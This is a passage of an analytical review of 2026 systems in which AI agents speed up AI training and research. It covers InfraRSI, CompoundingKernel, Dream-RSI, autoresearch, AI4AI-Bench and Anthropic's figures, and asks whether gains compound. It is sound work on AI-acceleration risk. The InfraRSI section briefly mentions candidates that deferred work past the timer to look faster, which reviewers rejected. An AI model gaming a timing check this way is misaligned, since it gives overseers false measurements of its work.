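The acceleration condition applies to a whole laboratory, and its inputs are hard to measure. Single systems are easier to examine, and many are already called "recursive self-improvement". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on the subject. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside test, from open-ended recursion, which also changes the test or the means of improvement. Nearly all of the papers study bounded self-refinement.

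Five questions show how much of a recursive loop a system contains:

1. What does the system change?
2. Is the gain in throughput, compute efficiency or the ceiling?
3. Does the gain survive at larger scale, in bigger models, longer runs or larger clusters?
4. Does the gain return to the system that found it?
5. Does the next round go faster because of the gain?

Question 5 needs a control. The tester runs the next round twice, once with the gain and once without it, and compares the progress. Without this comparison, a faster round might be due to easier problems, more chips or a newer language model. A gain can also feed back into the system that found it without noticeably speeding up the next round. AlphaEvolve's kernel cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, by only 1%.

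### InfraRSI and faster training

InfraRSI, which Tian, Mei and colleagues (2026) present in *Command Once, and Self-Evolve*, uses language models to speed up the training of other models. Like Sol-H3, it works under a contract that fixes the model, the data, the number of tokens per update and the optimiser's procedure, and allows only number formats on an approved list. Within those limits, it searches for launch settings and code changes that make each update finish sooner.

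Many of these changes work only in combination. Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Switching this off on one model, Gemma-4-26B, would have saved time but needed more memory than the chips had. InfraRSI switched it off and also added a compiler, a new attention kernel and a setting that freed memory, which together made training 2.75 times as fast. Simpler search programs had rejected these changes because each failed when tried alone.

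| Model and chips | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Speedup | Largest further speedup possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 H100s | 25.3% | 43.8% | 1.73× | 2.3× |
| Gemma-4-26B, 8 H200s | 6.4% | 17.6% | 2.75× | 5.7× |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 8 H200s | 29.3% | 45.4% | 1.55× | 2.2× |
| Qwen3.5-35B, 16 H100s | 8.7% | 13.2% | 1.51× | 7.6× |

The average speedup is 1.83×. The largest speedup came from the model with the lowest starting utilisation, which had the most waste to remove. The last column divides 100% by the new utilisation.

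These are throughput gains, although the test of equal results is short. The timing covers 20 updates, and the default rule lets the average loss differ by 3%, so slight damage to a full training run could go unnoticed. But when Tian and colleagues cut the tolerance to 0.1% on the 9-billion-parameter model, the search still reached 1.70×, against 1.74× under the default rule, so little of the speedup can depend on a loose tolerance. They also reviewed the source code and rejected candidates that had postponed part of an update until after the timer stopped.

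No test used more than 16 chips, and the only one that used two machines gave the smallest speedup. The best settings also depend on the chip. Splitting the work of each layer between two chips made an 8-billion-parameter model 24% faster on Nvidia's H20 but 4% slower on the H100. The H100 does arithmetic much faster, so the split saves less time than the extra communication adds.

InfraRSI feeds back a record of past trials, which it uses to choose starting settings for later searches. Tian and colleagues tested this on the 9-billion-parameter model. The search reached 1.82× with records from other types of chip, but only 1.70× with no records or with access to all eligible records. They report that only the first of these searches reached 90% of the best result, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best result is the 1.82×, that threshold is about 1.71×, so the other two searches missed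 it by roughly 0.01. They ran each condition once, so the records may help, but one good run is weak evidence that they do so reliably.

No experiment used the faster training to build a better version of the language model that proposes the changes.

### CompoundingKernel and repeated search

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that writes kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. For each problem, the system keeps an archive of every correct kernel found so far. A language model acting as controller reads the archive, picks a kernel to build on and suggests a direction. Another agent edits the code, compiles it and times it, and programs outside the model check the answer. All the agents run on Claude Opus 5.5, which stays fixed throughout.

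By 11 November 2026, the kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline of a public benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, across 209 problems. The benchmark's site timed them, so this figure is more trustworthy than one from the developers' machines. According to the site's estimates, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on the two largest groups of problems, where CompoundingKernel reached 4.04 and 3.62 times. Further improvements could therefore speed up its kernels in these groups by a factor of at most about 2.5 to 2.8.

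The archive can make ordinary search look like recursion. One kernel went from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline speed over 270 steps, each building on an earlier version. One step was a complete redesign of the attention code that ran at only 1.52 times the baseline speed, but two steps later its successor was the fastest version so far, so keeping slow kernels was clearly useful. However, a faster kernel in the archive doesn't make Claude better at writing kernels, and the agents didn't run on the kernels they wrote.

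Progress slowed over the run. In each group of problems, the first 15% of the time produced 73% to 85% of the rise in the average score. Part of the slowdown occurs because the score flattens as a kernel approaches the hardware limit, but nothing in the results suggests that early discoveries sped up later ones.

The search did speed up once, for another reason. Early in the run, agents reserved a chip while their code compiled, so the chips were busy only about 13% of the time. After a restart that moved compilation elsewhere and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. Agents prepared such fixes and people approved them. This improved the research process itself, but it has the same kind of limit as any throughput gain.

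Qu and colleagues have not yet measured what the kernels would do for a system that serves users. They expect a smaller gain than the benchmark shows, because such systems already use tuned kernels.

### A search that improves its own method

*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one round can speed up the next. The system improves its search policy, the code that decides which attempts to extend, how many to run in parallel and when to stop. After each round, it stores every attempt and its score. An agent then rewrites the policy several times and replays each version on the stored attempts to see what that version would have found, without running new attempts. The best version directs the next round.

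The control used the same agents and the same starting policy but never updated it. On two kernel-writing tasks, Dream-RSI matched the control's final kernel speed with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On two others, it found kernels 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast as the control's with a similar number of attempts.

This is the clearest evidence among these systems that later rounds went faster because of what earlier rounds had found. The saving is smaller than it appears, because Zheng and colleagues count only calls to the kernel-writing agent and leave out the work of improving the policy. A replay also can't show what untried attempts would have produced. The comparison shows only that an updated policy beats a fixed one, which is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

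### Autoresearch on small language models

Autoresearch, which Karpathy (2026) released in March 2026, is a much simpler loop. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves and discards it otherwise. People write the agent's instructions.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. He applied them to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026), a blog post that relays Karpathy's results, reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model and that the larger one had 24 layers. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

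That tests transfer to a larger model, which many such projects don't do, but both models are tiny. The original 24-layer run on the leaderboard of nanochat, the project that supplies the training code, used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP. A modern training run of 10^25 FLOP is about 230,000 times as large.

The results don't show how much of the gain is compute efficiency. Under a five-minute limit, a faster kernel lowers the loss just as a better learning method does, and the 11% is also a saving in time. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), one of the agents working on a similar nanochat task found that the attention software was slowing the run down. Separating the two gains would require counting the operations in each run.

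Karpathy reports that a second round cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, a further 8%. Before that round, he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project on fast training. The agent then tried new designs as well as new settings, and some of them helped. So a person supplied the new source of ideas, and the small models that the agent had improved were not used to run the agent.

### Longer runs

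Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, used Karpathy's training code to check whether gains from short runs hold up in longer runs. They gave research agents nine separate goals, such as using fewer tokens or less time to reach a set quality, and trained each candidate program for 10 minutes. They then trained six of the winning programs and the original program from scratch for an hour each.

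After 30 minutes, one of the six had reached a quality that the original program needed 1.76 times as many tokens to reach. After an hour, the original program had a lower loss than all six, at 0.9295 bits per byte compared with 0.9365 to 0.9765. Bits per byte is a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

The main reason is probably the learning rate. The token-saving program's learning rate had fallen to 2% of its starting value by about 27 minutes, and another program's had reached zero by about 24 minutes, so neither could learn much after that. These schedules suited a 10-minute test but not an hour of training. With a retuned schedule, the same designs might have kept more of their lead. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the complete programs than against each idea in them.

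Another experiment in *Auto-Research Arena* supports this reading. The researchers gave an agent a library of the earlier finds and let it search again with one-hour runs. The new program reached 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of parameters as the original. At equal FLOP its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original, so part of the gain is in compute efficiency. But the agent could adapt everything to one-hour runs. And because the comparison is with the original program, it doesn't show how much the library helped beyond what a search without it would have found. Neither experiment tested larger models.

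Researchers also disagree about whether agents of this kind do more than tune settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the agent's edits in autoresearch behave like a search over numerical settings, and that older optimisation programs do that search better. But one of those programs, TPE, came last of seven methods in *Auto-Research Arena*. The two results are compatible because TPE can only change settings on a fixed list. That may be enough to lower the loss in short runs, but a goal such as making the model smaller rewards changes to its design. For example, agents pursuing that goal found that one block of layers could be used eight times.

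### A learning rule discovered by machine

A new learning rule could in principle raise a ceiling, since it changes what a model learns from its experience. The best-known example comes from *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Their system trained a population of agents in many simulated environments and adjusted the agents' learning rule so that they learned better. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of Atari video games. It also beat several leading rules on tests that were not used to discover it, which is good evidence that it isn't just tuned to a few games.

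Higher scores alone don't establish a ceiling gain, because a slower rule might catch up with more training. The headline comparisons don't estimate where each rule's scores would level off, so whether the new rule raises a ceiling remains untested.

The search contains some feedback, because the agents learn with the current version of the rule while their experience improves it. But the finished rule trains game-playing agents and didn't replace the separate procedure that found it.

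### How well agents design algorithms

AI4AI-Bench tests whether language-model agents can improve learning algorithms when nobody tells them which part to change. Each of its ten tasks is a research project with working training code. An agent has four hours on one chip to rewrite the code and can check its ideas with a quick test. The benchmark then runs the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model with a separate program that the agent can't access. It does the same with the original code.

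A score of 0.1 means the new code did as well as the original, and 1.0 is a perfect result. Across 29 configurations of six systems, the mean was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the result was worse than the original.

The scale makes the agents look somewhat further from success than they are. In one task, a perfect score requires a model to predict every token of a text with certainty, which is impossible because language is never fully predictable. The number of attempts that made things worse doesn't depend on the scale.

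Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length or learning rate, and scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through its loss, training signal, update rule or data, and scored 0.226 on average. Stronger systems changed the algorithm more often, so the difference doesn't prove that these changes caused the higher scores. Giving the agents more reasoning effort raised the share that tried changing the algorithm from 8% to 64%, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196.

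The most striking success came on a task that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to solve puzzles. The original code's model solved 17% of the test puzzles, while models from several submissions solved all of them. The agents dropped reinforcement learning, generated puzzles with the best move at each step, and trained the model to copy those moves. This method works only where a program can calculate the right answer. The result also doesn't prove a ceiling gain, because the original method had only 12 hours.

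Gains were much smaller in some tasks closer to ordinary language-model training. In fine-tuning a coding model, the best of 28 results was 13.8%, compared with 12.7% for the original code. In a distillation task, the best was 44.9%, compared with 43.6%. With so many attempts, chance alone could put the best result slightly above the original.

Chi and colleagues argue that recursive self-improvement must compound mainly through algorithms, because hardware limits the gains from systems engineering and the supply of text limits those from data. A better algorithm benefits every later training run, but it gives a single multiplier unless models trained with it find the next improvement sooner. The benchmark doesn't test this, since nobody used the new algorithms to train the agents that wrote them.

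### Better scaffolds and better models

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, also called a harness, which includes the instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them. Changing the scaffold can change the results even if the model stays the same. In *Prime Agent* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run under one scaffold as under another. Dream-RSI improved an agent's scaffold and raised the agent's score on a test of command-line tasks by more than 8 points, with the model fixed.

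To separate the two causes, a tester should run the old and new models under both the old and new scaffolds. Suppose the old model scores 30 with the old scaffold and 45 with the new one, while the new model scores 33 and 48. The new scaffold then adds 15 points and the new model only 3. Someone who saw only the 30 and the 48 might credit the whole 18-point gain to the model.

*RSIGym* (2026) makes part of this comparison. Its agents can improve a target model by training it or by changing its scaffold. In one run on software tasks, training raised the score from 0.344 to 0.600 under the same scaffold, so the scaffold can't explain the rise. The paper warns that such results come from single evaluations on small sets of problems, and reports cases where training made the model worse.

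A better scaffold may speed up research, but it does not change the training method's scaling curve. Counting it as a compute-efficiency gain would give a false idea of how much room for improvement remains.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reports that on one internal task, speeding up training code, Claude's speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. Each figure compares the speed of Claude's finished code with that of the code it started from. The task stayed the same while the Claude model changed, so the rise shows that newer models are better at this kind of engineering, not that Anthropic's own training became 17 times as fast.

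If the finished code carries out the same training, the 52× is a throughput gain. In that case, if the hardware is also the same, the starting code's utilisation must have been below 2%, because 52 times 2% is already more than 100%. Production code that engineers have already tuned has far less waste to remove. If Claude also reduced the number of operations, part of the 52× would be a compute-efficiency gain, and the speedup alone isn't enough to tell the two gains apart.

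By Amdahl's law, such a speedup might do little for research as a whole. If running code of this kind takes 10% of a research project's time, a 3× speedup makes the project about 7% faster, and a 52× speedup makes it about 11% faster.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures who directs the work, not how fast it goes. If that work used to take 26% of research time and Claude now did it instantly, research would be at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Claude may also speed up work that people lead, which this estimate leaves out.

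The same caution applies to another figure from Anthropic, relayed by Chen, Wang and Qu, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. They add that Anthropic still considers choosing which problems matter a bottleneck, which more code does not remove.

Anthropic also says that it has found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This figure bears more directly than its others on whether the next round goes faster, but it doesn't rule out a smaller lasting speedup, such as 1.5 times. All of these figures are self-reported, and outsiders have not reproduced them.

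### The systems compared

A blank cell means that no published result answers the question.

| System | What it changes | Kind and size of gain | Survives at larger scale? | Returns to its finder? | Next round faster because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraRSI | Training settings and code | Throughput, 1.83× on average | 1.51× on 16 chips, the largest test | Records of past trials do | 1.82× with some records, 1.70× without; one run each |
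| CompoundingKernel | Kernels | Throughput, 4.40× on a benchmark | | No | |
| Dream-RSI | Its own search policy | Fewer attempts for the same kernel speed | | Yes | Yes, 1.79 and 2.43 times fewer attempts on two tasks |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | 11% less time; throughput and efficiency not separated | Yes, from 12 to 24 layers | No | |
| Six programs from *Auto-Research Arena* | Training code for a small model | Up to 1.76 times fewer tokens at 30 minutes | No, all six behind after an hour | No | |
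| Rule found by Oh and colleagues | Reinforcement learning rule | Higher scores; ceiling not tested | | Only during the search | |
| Agents in AI4AI-Bench | Training algorithms | Mean score 0.166, with the original code at 0.1 | | No | |
| Claude on Anthropic's training-code task | Training code | About 52× in speed, probably mostly throughput | | | |
| Claude in Anthropic's research | 26% of research and development, as leader | | | Yes, through work on later models | No sustained doubling found |
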